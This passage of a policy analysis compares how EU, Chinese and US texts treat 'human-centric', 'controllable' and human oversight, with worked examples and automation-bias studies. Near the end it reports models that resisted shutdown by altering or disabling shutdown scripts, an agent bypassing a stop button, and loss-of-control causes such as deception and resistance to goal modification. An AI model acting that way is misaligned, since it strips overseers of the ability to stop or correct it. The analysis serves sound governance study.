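| Final text, July 2026 | Companies take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", with no guaranteed level for any individual |

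The Commission proposed removing the duty from companies entirely. In its text, included in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), it argued that a single rule did not suit all companies and that the cost fell mainly on smaller ones. Parliament restored the duty for companies and deleted the remark about costs, but agreed that they should no longer have to ensure a result. In the final text, the legislators kept Parliament's version of the duty and restored the Commission's remark about costs.

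The authorities never supervised compliance with the stricter version. Supervision and enforcement started on 2 August 2026, according to a Commission Q&A quoted by SAIG, and the softer version had replaced the stricter one six days earlier.

In practice, a company must now take some measure, such as offering a course or written guidance. Deployers of high-risk systems will have a stricter duty to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and training.

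### China, the OECD and the United States

The Chinese counterpart of "human-centric" is 以人为本, or "putting people first". China's Ethical Norms of 2021 use the phrase under the heading of human well-being. Like the European definition, the passage calls for respect for human rights, but it also gives priority to the public interest and aims for harmony between people and machines. The European guidelines start from the individual's dignity. The difference matters when a system benefits most people at the expense of a few, as a surveillance tool might.

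The article on AI that entered China's Cybersecurity Law in January 2026 provides for better ethical norms but does not use the phrase "human-centric". China's 2026 ethics review measures require reviewers to assess human well-being. This gives the idea a procedure and someone responsible for it, which Article 1 of the EU AI Act does not. But without an agreed measure of well-being, reviewers can more easily establish that a developer has made a case for its project than that the project will make people better off.

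When the OECD revised its AI principles in 2024, it changed the heading of the one on human-centred values and fairness to refer to the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, but kept "human-centred values" in the text below. The United States adheres to the principles.

In the United States, neither the 2020 order for federal agencies nor Order 14319 includes "human-centric" among its principles. The closest expression is in Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, which aims at American dominance in AI to promote "human flourishing", economic competitiveness and national security. The 2023 risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology does use "human centricity", but it is voluntary. A company selling AI to the US government must therefore meet specific contract terms on truth-seeking, but these orders create no contract terms on being "human-centric".

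### Can so vague a term bind anyone?

Article 1 uses "human-centric" without defining it, as Krištofík points out. If an employer called a system that tracks warehouse workers human-centric because it prevents accidents, and the workers objected that it treats them like machines, the clause would not settle who was right.

Krištofík also objects that the 2019 definition sets humans against machines and values the environment only as far as it sustains people. He proposes a framework that treats people, machines and their surroundings as parts of one network. That might protect the environment better, but it would make the term even harder to test. Mesarčík and Slosiarová (2026), in *Between Principle and Practice*, measure the Act against digital humanism, a school of thought that wants technology to protect people and strengthen democracy. They conclude that the Act only partially fulfils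 digital humanism's principles, despite its attention to fundamental rights.

The usual reply is that courts read a law's articles in light of its purpose, which is why Krištofík still considers the term important. The EU's Court of Justice did this in *Google Spain* (2014), a data protection case. It found the aim of a high level of protection in the first article and a recital of a 1995 directive, and relied on that aim to interpret the directive broadly. It held that a search engine may have to remove links to lawful pages about a person, although the directive did not mention search engines.

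The AI Act's clause is a less certain guide, because it combines protection with the internal market, the uptake of AI and innovation. A company can cite uptake and innovation to argue for a narrow reading. The clause is most likely to matter where an article is ambiguous, for instance on whether the chatbot's pleading is "purposefully manipulative". It could not require a private employer to assess its hiring tool's effects on fundamental rights, because Article 27 lists who has to do that. The Court will have few chances to apply the clause to high-risk systems before the rules for those systems start to apply in December 2027.

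## Controllable in Chinese ethics documents and regulations

The Chinese word for "controllable", 可控, does not specify who has control or over what. In cybersecurity and procurement policy, officials used it to mean control by the Chinese state and Chinese buyers over technology and its suppliers. In AI ethics, it usually means people's control over an AI system. A hospital's AI system would be controllable only in the cybersecurity sense if it ran a Chinese model on Chinese chips and no foreign company could cut it off, but it kept running after a doctor told it to stop.

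Both senses are still current, and the set phrases in which the word appears do not reliably tell them apart.

### Control over technology and suppliers

"Secure and controllable" (安全可控) caused a trade dispute well before it became a principle of AI ethics. In 2014, China's banking regulator and three other agencies told banks that about 75% of their information technology should be secure and controllable by 2019. Foreign suppliers feared that the phrase meant "Chinese" and protested, and the regulator suspended its detailed rules the next year. The National Security Law of 2015 then made "secure and controllable" a national aim for core network technology, critical infrastructure and important information systems.

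The Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 June 2017, together with trial measures for reviewing network products and services that might affect national security. Reviewers had to examine a product's "security and controllability", which covered the risk that someone might illegally take over or interrupt the product, weaknesses in its supply chain, and the risk that the vendor might exploit customers' data or their dependence on the product. GB/T 36630.1, a national standard from 2018, defines the term through the buyer's rights to dispose of its own data, control the product and choose between products. These rights protect the buyer from losing control to the vendor, rather than to the product itself.

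The Cybersecurity Law uses softer wording. It requires governments to promote "secure and trustworthy" (安全可信) products, and regulations from 2021 require operators of critical infrastructure to give such products priority when buying. The 2020 review measures, which replaced the 2017 version, no longer list controllability as a criterion, but they still address much of the same concern. Their criteria include the diversity of a product's sources and the risk that politics, diplomacy or trade might interrupt supply.

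The change was partial, and AI policy has used both vocabularies. In 2021, Liu, Yang and Gao published an article on the ethical supervision of AI as part of a series on AI safety and "self-reliant and controllable" (自主可控) development. The article is about rights, responsibility and social trust, although the series title refers to national self-reliance. An industry federation used "secure and trustworthy" in the title of its 2024 guidelines on managing AI applications.

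### People's power over the system

The 2019 Governance Principles also use "secure and controllable", but list it alongside fairness, privacy and shared responsibility. The passage under that heading is about making AI systems more transparent, reliable and resistant to interference, not about who supplies them.

In the Ethical Norms of 2021, the same committee used "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信) instead. Under this clause, people should have full power to make their own decisions and the right to choose whether to accept an AI service. They should also have the right to withdraw from an interaction with AI or suspend an AI system's operation at any time. The clause adds that AI must always remain under human control, but it does not explain "trustworthy".

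These rights are broad, but it is unclear who holds them. A tenant could refuse to deal with her landlord's chatbot or leave halfway through a conversation. It is less clear whether she could also suspend the chatbot for every other tenant, because the clause gives the right to "humans" without separating users from operators or the public. Under the Norms, suppliers should also offer a simple way to opt out of AI and be ready to help "relevant parties" intervene in a system in accordance with the law. Because a breach carried no penalty, nobody had to decide who those parties were.

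China's 2023 proposal for international rules, the Global AI Governance Initiative, separates controllability from the government's worry about foreign suppliers. The government calls for AI that is more secure, reliable, controllable and fair. Elsewhere in the document, it demands that anyone providing AI to another country respect that country's sovereignty and laws.

### From principle to review question

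Chinese law already required some human control over AI. Since March 2022, provisions on recommendation algorithms have required operators to set up mechanisms for manual intervention and to let users switch off algorithmic recommendations. In 2023, the science ministry and nine other bodies issued general measures on ethics reviews for science and technology. Reviewers had to check, before a project started, that algorithms, models and systems complied with several principles, including controllability, according to *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The measures did not define controllability.

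A draft of special rules for AI followed in August 2025 and is available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The final version, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), or Trial Measures for AI Ethics Review and Services, applies to AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks, for instance to human dignity, health or public order. Both versions include "controllable and trustworthy" among their general principles and explain it in Article 15, which lists what reviewers should focus on.

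| August 2025 draft | Final measures | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Adopt robust design and other relevant measures" so that systems withstand open environments, extreme conditions and disruptive factors | Can the robustness of the system be guaranteed against these conditions? | The reference to design measures went; the result stayed |
| The measures should also assure that end-users can "control, guide, and intervene in" basic operations | Can users' control, guidance and intervention in basic operations be guaranteed? | An instruction became a question about the same three powers |
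| Someone can take timely remedial measures in an emergency | Has the applicant drawn up plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies? | A result became a document |

The change from instructions to questions in Article 15 matters less than it may seem, because both versions address reviewers, and a committee that answers "no" can refuse approval. The Chinese text also still uses a demanding verb, 保障, which means to guarantee or safeguard. The unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) is weaker, and has reviewers ask whether users "are able to" control the system. If one skilled operator stopped a machine once, that would show that users are able to stop it, but would hardly guarantee that they always can.

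The change to the emergency provision is more serious. Under the draft, reviewers would have considered whether a remedy was possible. Under the final text, a company can pass this part of the review by having two plans, even if neither would work. By the definition used here, that leaves this part of "controllable" with little substance. The industry ministry has partly made up for this in its official explanation of the measures, under which reviewers should also consider whether emergency plans are appropriate and workable. That criterion comes from the 2023 measures, which still apply to anything the AI measures don't cover.

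The final measures replace the 2021 Norms' rights to refuse, leave and suspend with a more limited power over "basic operations", but someone now has to ask about that power before a project goes ahead. The measures contain no test for it and leave open whether "basic operations" would include, for example, stopping an agent that has already begun a long task.

Sources give different dates for the draft and the final text. CSET dates the draft to 7 August 2025, while China Law & Practice's *Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025) gives 22 August. A gap between signing and publication would explain this, though neither source confirms it. The final text is dated 20 March 2026 and took effect that day. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards,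 dates it to 2 April, and Geopolitechs to 3 April. The ministry announced the measures on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Companies therefore formally had to comply about two weeks before the announcement.

The number of issuing bodies also varies, in this case because the list changed between the draft and the final measures. CSET names eleven bodies for the draft, and SESEC names ten for the final measures. The final list drops the culture and tourism ministry and the financial regulator, and adds the education ministry.

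### One project under review

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou wants to develop software that lets a tower crane plan and carry out lifts by itself. Loads would pass over people, so the risk is greater than in everyday life, and the company can't use the simplified procedure, which needs only two committee members. The project leader has to apply before the work begins.

The application goes to the company's own ethics committee. The 2023 measures require the committee to have at least seven members, including some from outside the company. The AI measures also require expertise in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. A company without a suitable committee can commission a review from a service centre set up by the authorities. The application must cover the algorithms, data sources, test methods and intended users, and include a risk assessment, plans for monitoring and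 emergencies, and a written promise to follow the ethics rules.

As evidence of control, the committee would see a design that lets the site operator use a handset to stop a lift, redirect the load or mark areas the crane must avoid, along with the company's plan for testing these functions. It would probably see few test results, because the measures ask for test methods and the software does not exist yet. At this stage, the committee can only judge whether the crane is likely to be controllable.

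The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to approve the project, reject it, or ask for changes and review it again, though it can extend the period for complex cases. At least five members must attend, and if exactly five do, approval takes four votes under the two-thirds rule in the 2023 measures. If the handset relied on a single radio channel and the members wanted a wired backup, they could have approved the project with modifications under the 2023 measures. The AI measures omit that option, so the committee has to review the revised design before approving the project. Geopolitechs translates this outcome as "approval after modification", but the Chinese text means a further review.

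The crane then needs a second opinion, because it is on a list of three kinds of project that require expert re-examination:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with safety or health risks.

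Because the developer is a private company, it applies to the provincial authorities, which appoint at least five experts and respond within 30 days. The experts consider whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, but they do not have to test the crane. The committee then makes the final decision in light of their view.

The committee may get better evidence at a follow-up review, which it normally has to carry out at least every six months for listed projects and every twelve for others. By the first review, the company may have a prototype and a log of 200 stop commands. In 196 cases the crane stopped and stayed still. In the other four, the planning software treated the stop as a fault and resumed the lift.

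The stop button works 98% of the time, but the four failures are a safety concern for anyone standing under the load. They are the only evidence in the file about corrigibility, the system's disposition to accept correction. The committee can suspend or end the project because of them. But the measures don't require the company to run such a test, and they set no pass mark that the committee could use to judge whether 98% is enough. The measures also cover only control by users, which leaves out the workers under the crane.

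### Exemptions and penalties

The company might avoid the expert re-examination if it were building a public chatbot that could influence opinion. Article 26 waives that step if the rules on synthetic media, recommendation algorithms or generative AI already require registration, filing or approval, and if that process includes compliance with ethics requirements. In its explanation, the ministry describes the waiver as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The 2023 measures had a similar exemption, but in CSET's translation it mentions only regulatory measures "such as administrative examination and approval". The AI version adds registration and filing.

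The exemption removes only the second opinion, so the company's own committee must still review the chatbot, including users' control over it. But a regulator that checks a chatbot mainly for unlawful content may learn little about whether a user can stop it halfway through a task. In that case, only the committee that the company appointed would judge users' control.

SESEC notes that penalties come from other laws. The draft named only the Science and Technology Progress Law, under which authorities can stop a project, recover public money and bar those responsible from publicly funded research. The final measures add the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. These three laws allow heavier fines, but only if the company has also broken one of them.

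The 2023 measures list the main breaches, including forging documents to obtain approval, starting without approval, skipping a required re-examination and going beyond what the committee approved. The list does not mention building a system that users cannot control, though it has a general heading for other violations. The Hangzhou company would commit a breach if it started work without asking the committee, even if its crane stopped every time. If it reported its four failed stops, it would risk a suspension.

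A developer whose project falls under the measures therefore has to obtain a review before starting, show how users will control the system, prepare monitoring and emergency plans, and report changes in risk. The measures list "controllable and trustworthy" as one of six headings for reviewers and give it no priority, so they offer limited support for Geopolitechs' view that China emphasises controllability more than the OECD principles or the EU AI Act do. Committees in some provinces may apply the heading more strictly than those in others. In May 2026, the ministry began a pilot programme in selected regions to work out how to run the reviews, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

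### "Always under human control"

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications on 19 May 2026. They do not create new rules, as SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) explains. The April draft had six principles, including "safety and controllability", according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines* (2026). The final guidelines have nine, including one that appears in SESEC's *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) as "Ensure Control and Trustworthiness: Control Remains with Humans".

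The first seven of the nine match the principles in Article 3 of the ethics review measures, in the same order. TC260 seems to have adopted the list that ten government bodies issued two months earlier, and with it the wording of the 2021 Norms.

The guidelines clearly use "controllable" to mean under human control. *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) quotes the passage "the leadership over AI applications belongs to humans". Under the guidelines, developers and providers should build in ways for people to control the system and intervene at key stages, and people should keep the ability to judge, supervise and correct what it does. Service providers should also guarantee a right to opt out, which restores part of the 2021 clause that the review measures omit. Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the text.

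The guidelines are less clear about which humans should lead. SESEC reads them as putting national interest and social order ahead of individual well-being. On that reading, a provider could limit what its users can do with a system and still keep it under human control.

"Secure and controllable" has also come to mean controllable by humans. On 30 November 2026, a subcommittee of China's national science ethics commission published guidelines for research on intelligent robots, with "secure and controllable, human supervision" as one of five principles. According to People's Daily's report (2026), the aim is to ensure that humans can intervene where necessary and have final control over a robot's decisions and actions. The guidelines are for reference only, but they use the same phrase that alarmed foreign technology suppliers a decade earlier.

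TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is also non-binding, and it covers both senses. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added a principle of "trustworthy application and prevention of loss of control". It treated AI escaping human control as a risk to human survival. It also used "loss of control" (失控) for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In that case, the authorities would lose control over information, though the AI system might still follow all its instructions.

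The committee kept the principle in the next version, which it released on 14 September 2026, as 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports. TC260's *人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (2026) lists the risk that foreign export controls might cut off chips and software. It also describes reports of models that kept running after a shutdown command and changed or disabled the shutdown script, and it presents these cases as challenges to a system's "operational controllability" and "interruptibility". This sense of controllability is much closer to corrigibility than the question about users in the ethics review measures, but the framework does not require companies to test for it.

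The framework also calls for keeping AI "always under human control", using the same Chinese words as the 2021 Norms (始终处于人类控制之下). President Xi Jinping had used the phrase at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. Xinhua's commentary on the speech (2026) links it to his call to "ensure AI is secure and controllable", so here too that older phrase refers to human control.

The words around the phrase have changed, though. In the Norms, it followed a statement that people could refuse a service, leave a conversation or suspend a system. In Xi's speech and Framework 3.0, it accompanies a list of things for governments to build (laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response), with no mention of an individual's right to switch a system off.

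China's account of the November 2026 summit between Xi and President Trump used the phrase again, saying that the two countries should keep AI always under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Here too it means control over the technology, not over its suppliers, but it creates no duty for any company. Both governments could accept the phrase without agreeing on whether the human in control should be a user, a developer or an official.

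## Human oversight in the EU AI Act and its technical standard

The EU AI Act's closest term to "controllable" is "human oversight". Article 14 specifies that this means control by the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system, whereas the Chinese texts leave open whose control they mean. Between 2021 and 2024, legislators relaxed the requirement that overseers be able to understand the system and made the duty to provide a stop function more exact. No version required anyone to show that overseers notice when the system is wrong.

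### Three models from 2019

"Human agency and oversight" was the first of the seven requirements in the expert group's guidelines. As *Human Agency and Oversight* explains, the group tied it to people's right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The guidelines offered three models:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle. For a hiring tool, a recruiter could step in on each application.
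- **Human-on-the-loop:** people can intervene while designing the system and then monitor its operation.
- **Human-in-command:** people oversee the system's overall activity and decide when and how to use it. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that this includes deciding not to use it at all.

The group thought that intervention in every decision was often neither possible nor desirable. It proposed instead that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more checks and governance the system needs. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), repeats this principle in its guide to Article 14. The group's assessment list also asked developers about a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation.

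In Article 14 of its 2021 proposal, the Commission listed abilities that overseers should have, rather than adopting the three models. These abilities are easier to check one by one.

### How the wording of Article 14 changed

The European Parliament published its amendments next to the Commission's text, so the first two versions are easy to compare.

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
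|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | "fully understand the capacities and limitations" | "sufficiently understand the relevant capacities and limitations" | "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" |
| Faults | Overseers can detect and address them "as soon as possible" | Same | Overseers monitor "in view of detecting and addressing" them |
| Qualifier | "as appropriate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate" |
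| Stop function | A "stop" button or similar procedure | The system must halt "in a safe state", with an exception | The system must halt "in a safe state", with no exception |

No provider of a system built on a neural network could have met a requirement that used the word "fully", since even researchers cannot fully explain such networks. Parliament proposed "sufficiently", and it is not clear who chose "properly". The word "relevant" narrows the duty further. A recruiter needs to know that a hiring tool scores people with career breaks badly, but not how the developer trained it. An inspector could test this knowledge with a short quiz. However, the provider writes the instructions, so it is the first to decide which limitations are relevant.

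The final article no longer mentions how quickly people should be able to notice faults. Suppose a hiring tool starts rejecting everyone with a foreign degree, and the recruiters take three weeks to notice. Under the first two versions, an authority could have asked whether the design allowed them to notice sooner. It can still ask whether they were able to monitor the tool properly.

The proportionality wording qualifies every ability on the list, including the ability to stop the system. "As appropriate" already gave providers some flexibility, and "proportionate" lets them weigh the burden of a measure against the risk. A separate sentence can make the duty stricter by requiring oversight commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider that turns a scoring tool into an agent that conducts interviews would therefore have to offer more oversight.

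The term "safe state" specifies how the system should stop. An abrupt stop can itself do harm, for instance if an insulin pump freezes halfway through a dose. A hiring tool might reach a safe state by holding undecided applications in a queue instead of rejecting them. A tester can press the stop button and check whether the system reaches that state.

Parliament would have waived the requirement for a safe stop if human interference would increase the risks or "negatively impact the performance". The provider of any system that outperforms people on average could have tried to use that exception. The negotiators dropped it, but a provider can still argue that a stop function is not "appropriate and proportionate" for its system.

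Article 14 doesn't directly require a system to accept being stopped. The nearest passage is in Recital 73, under which oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system cannot override its built-in constraints and "is responsive to the human operator". This is close to corrigibility, but recitals are not binding. The omission hardly matters for software that only scores CVs. For an agent that runs a recruitment campaign over several days, a working stop button is not enough if the agent can bypass it, as the off-switch game showed. If the agent did bypass the button, an authority could still find a breach because the stop procedure would not have halted the agent, but it would be harder to show beforehand that this might happen.

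The article's only numerical requirement applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before a deployer acts on it. Parliament added that they must also have training and authority. In the final text, however, EU or national law can lift the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the uses where a false match can do the most damage.

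*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, narrowed the scope of Article 14 without changing its wording. For AI in some regulated products, the Commission can limit the oversight requirements if product law already protects people equally well. Machinery is now outside the article's scope, so an autonomous tower crane like the one in the Hangzhou example would come under the EU's machinery rules instead. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to those rules that apply by August 2028.

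### What moves to the deployer

A provider cannot supervise its customers' staff, so Article 14 lets it build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider must build in measures only "when technically feasible".

Article 26 sets out deployers' oversight duties. The 2021 proposal required deployers (then called "users") to follow the provider's instructions but otherwise let them organise oversight as they liked. Parliament wanted them to ensure that overseers were competent, qualified and trained, and had "the necessary resources" to supervise effectively. The final text requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

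"Resources" became "support", and the reference to effective supervision disappeared. Parliament had put authority in Article 14, but it became the deployer's responsibility. The deployer also remains free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's measures. According to the German technology association VDE, the deployer's other tasks include using suitable input data and suspending the system if there are risks or malfunctions.

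From December 2027, the provider of a hiring tool must therefore make it possible for a recruiter to override a score, and the employer must choose a recruiter who knows how to do so and has the authority. Neither article limits how many applications the recruiter handles in an hour. An authority could argue that a recruiter without enough time lacks "the necessary support", but the employer could reply that the Act leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

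An employer can't avoid these duties by having a recruiter approve every decision. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) announce further guidelines on the duties themselves, and the Omnibus added Article 26 to the subjects those further guidelines must cover. None of these guidelines are binding.

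### What the draft standard contains

A harmonised standard could settle much of what the article leaves open. The European standards bodies first planned a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight. By March 2026, they had moved transparency and human oversight into a separate part, prEN 18229-3, according to *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026), an entry from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. Germany's standards body, DIN, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

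That enquiry may have been the last vote on the text. In October 2025, the standards bodies allowed drafts under the AI Act to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The Commission would still have to cite the standard in the Official Journal.

The draft's table of contents, available free from DIN, lists three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. If these terms have their usual meanings, the people overseeing a hiring tool could check a sample of its past decisions, step in when it flags a case, or watch it as it runs.

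Continuous monitoring resembles the 2019 human-on-the-loop model. Retrospective review differs from human-in-the-loop because the person sees the case after the system produces its output. That may be acceptable for a rejection the employer can withdraw, but it would be too late to stop a crane from dropping a load. The headings do not show when a provider may choose each category, though the draft has a clause on selecting measures and documenting the choice.

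Four functions then follow, with names that come largely from Article 14:

| Function in the draft | Wording in Article 14 | What it could mean for a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | "disregard" the output | The recruiter decides without using the score |
| Override | "override" the output | She invites an applicant the tool rejected |
| Reverse | "reverse" the output | She withdraws a rejection that has already gone out |
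| Safe state transition | halt "in a safe state" | The tool stops and holds undecided applications |

Under the article, overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation. The list of functions has no separate heading for this ability.

Another clause deals with the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". One example would be software that disconnects part of a power grid within milliseconds, too fast for an operator to react. Parliament's abandoned exception covered cases where stopping the system would be unwise, whereas this heading refers to cases where real-time intervention is impossible. Unless the test for impossibility is strict, a provider that built a system to act too fast for people could use its own design choice to justify having no real-time oversight. The clause is in the part on risk management, which also covers reaction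 times and "overload and conflict", so the standard may bring back some of the concern with speed that the legislators dropped.

The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of this tendency, so a test would go further. The testing clause is probably short, because it starts on page 21, as do the clause on awareness and the next subject.

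### 2,000 applications a day

If a large employer's hiring tool processes 2,000 applications a day and four recruiters each spend six hours a day overseeing it, they have about 43 seconds for each application. The employer would need 28 recruiters to spend five minutes on each one.

Now suppose the tool wrongly rejects 60 suitable applicants a day, and 20 of them are among the 100 applications it flags as uncertain. The employer could have the recruiters check every application, check only the 100 flagged ones, or check a random 200 afterwards.

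| Arrangement | Applications checked | Time for each | Wrong rejections among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every application | 2,000 | 43 seconds | 60 |
| Check flagged applications | 100 | 14.4 minutes | 20 |
| Check a random sample afterwards | 200 | 7.2 minutes | About 6 |

Checking everything is safest only if recruiters can recognise a mistake in 43 seconds. If they catch 80% of the mistakes in the flagged group, they correct 16 a day. A quick check of all 2,000 would have to catch at least 27% of the mistakes to correct as many.

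Checking a random sample corrects the fewest mistakes directly, but it lets the employer estimate how many the tool makes overall. Alerts can't do this, because the tool raises none when it gives a wrong result a high confidence score. Continuous monitoring of daily totals might reveal a sudden jump in rejections, though it would probably miss a steady error. The best choice depends on how often overseers catch mistakes, which neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to measure.

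### Do human overseers catch errors?

Experiments suggest that people often follow a system when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of cases correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly, the middle group 25% and the most experienced 46%.

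Recruiters face a similar problem. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs and randomly varied the quality of the AI advice they received. Recruiters given better advice were less accurate than those given worse advice, spent less time on each CV and more often simply accepted the recommendation. This is a difficulty for the law, because a provider that improves its system's accuracy may make the people overseeing it less attentive.

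In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI systems, some of which favoured a particular racial group. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose its candidates up to 90% of the time. A human reviewer may therefore pass on the discrimination that oversight is supposed to prevent.

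There is also contrary evidence from real work. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff at a child-welfare hotline who used a risk score to decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had caused the tool to show some wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had their own information about each case, which participants in an experiment may lack. A recruiter with only 43 seconds and a score is in a weaker position to notice errors.

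### Testing the overseer as well as the button

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two very different ways an authority could check compliance. In one, an auditor would use a checklist to confirm that there is a stop button and that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. This kind of audit costs little, but an employer could pass it even if its recruiters approved whatever the AI tool suggested.

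The alternative is to observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right decisions. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that this takes time and expertise, and that results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat a test after a software update or a change of staff. Some errors have no agreed definition. Fairness, for example, has several meanings that a system cannot satisfy all at once. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an empirical test where a checklist gives no clear result. Their position paper tests neither method, but it warns persuasively that without concrete criteria, a company could defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best possible.

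AESIA's non-binding guide recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces mistakes to test whether its users rely on it too much. The employer in the example could plant 20 wrong rejections among a day's applications and count how many the recruiters catch. If they caught only five, the employer would know that its oversight was failing, even though all the controls worked. It would have to remove the planted cases before they affected a real applicant. Airports run a similar test by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray scans of real bags.

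The guide also recommends testing staff after training to check that they have absorbed it. The provider is to supply an interface for monitoring the system, and the deployer is to run acceptance tests on the system before using it. In one of the guide's examples, a system that grants social aid, staff would see how accurate the predictions have been and whether similar families received similar results, which would give them something to compare a recommendation against.

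Defenders of oversight rules can fairly reply that the law can require more than a button. Article 26 already requires training, authority and support, and the hotline study suggests that people in the right conditions do catch errors. A law could also set a minimum time per case, limit the length of a shift or require a minimum score on planted errors. Training alone is unlikely to be enough, given how the experienced radiologists performed. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats human oversight as one control within a wider set of governance measures, which is sensible if even good overseers miss many errors.

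The draft standard is unlikely to include a rule on how much time recruiters have to review applications. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The provider of a hiring tool does not decide how many recruiters its customers employ. The presumption of conformity covers the requirements for the system, not the deployer's duties in Article 26. The Commission could recommend realistic workloads in its guidelines on that article, but an employer that allowed 43 seconds per application would not break the law merely by ignoring them.

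## Loss of control in rules for the most capable models

The EU's rules on human oversight mostly concern the people in charge and the controls they have. A newer group of rules, for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, also addresses whether the model itself might deceive its developer, resist a change to its goals or copy itself to another computer. These rules take their vocabulary from safety research, including the term "loss of control", which means a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Pistillo (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, points out that the term appears in California's SB 53, a US Senate bill and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

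The new rules describe the danger of losing control more exactly than the older rules describe "controllable", but they set no minimum level of control. They mostly require a company to write a plan, run tests that it largely designs itself, or report an incident.

### From Recital 110 to the Code of Practice

The AI Act comes closest to the term "loss of control" in Recital 110. Its list of risks that international bodies have identified includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. Because it is a recital, it matters mainly as a guide to interpreting Article 55.

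Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the extracts in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the provider must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. A systemic risk is specific to the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, for instance through harm to public health or safety. Ignoring a stop command during a minor task, such as sorting one person's photographs, would hardly meet this definition by itself.

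Article 55 does not list the risks a provider must assess, so a provider that has not signed the Code of Practice could argue that loss of control is too speculative to include. The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the Code. The chairs describe it as a voluntary tool in a statement available on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, and they expected its safety and security chapter to concern only about 5 to 15 companies.

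That chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) makes loss of control one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The others are weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and names possible causes such as deception, power-seeking and resistance to goal modification. Article 14 requires a stop function, but this definition also covers a model that disables one.

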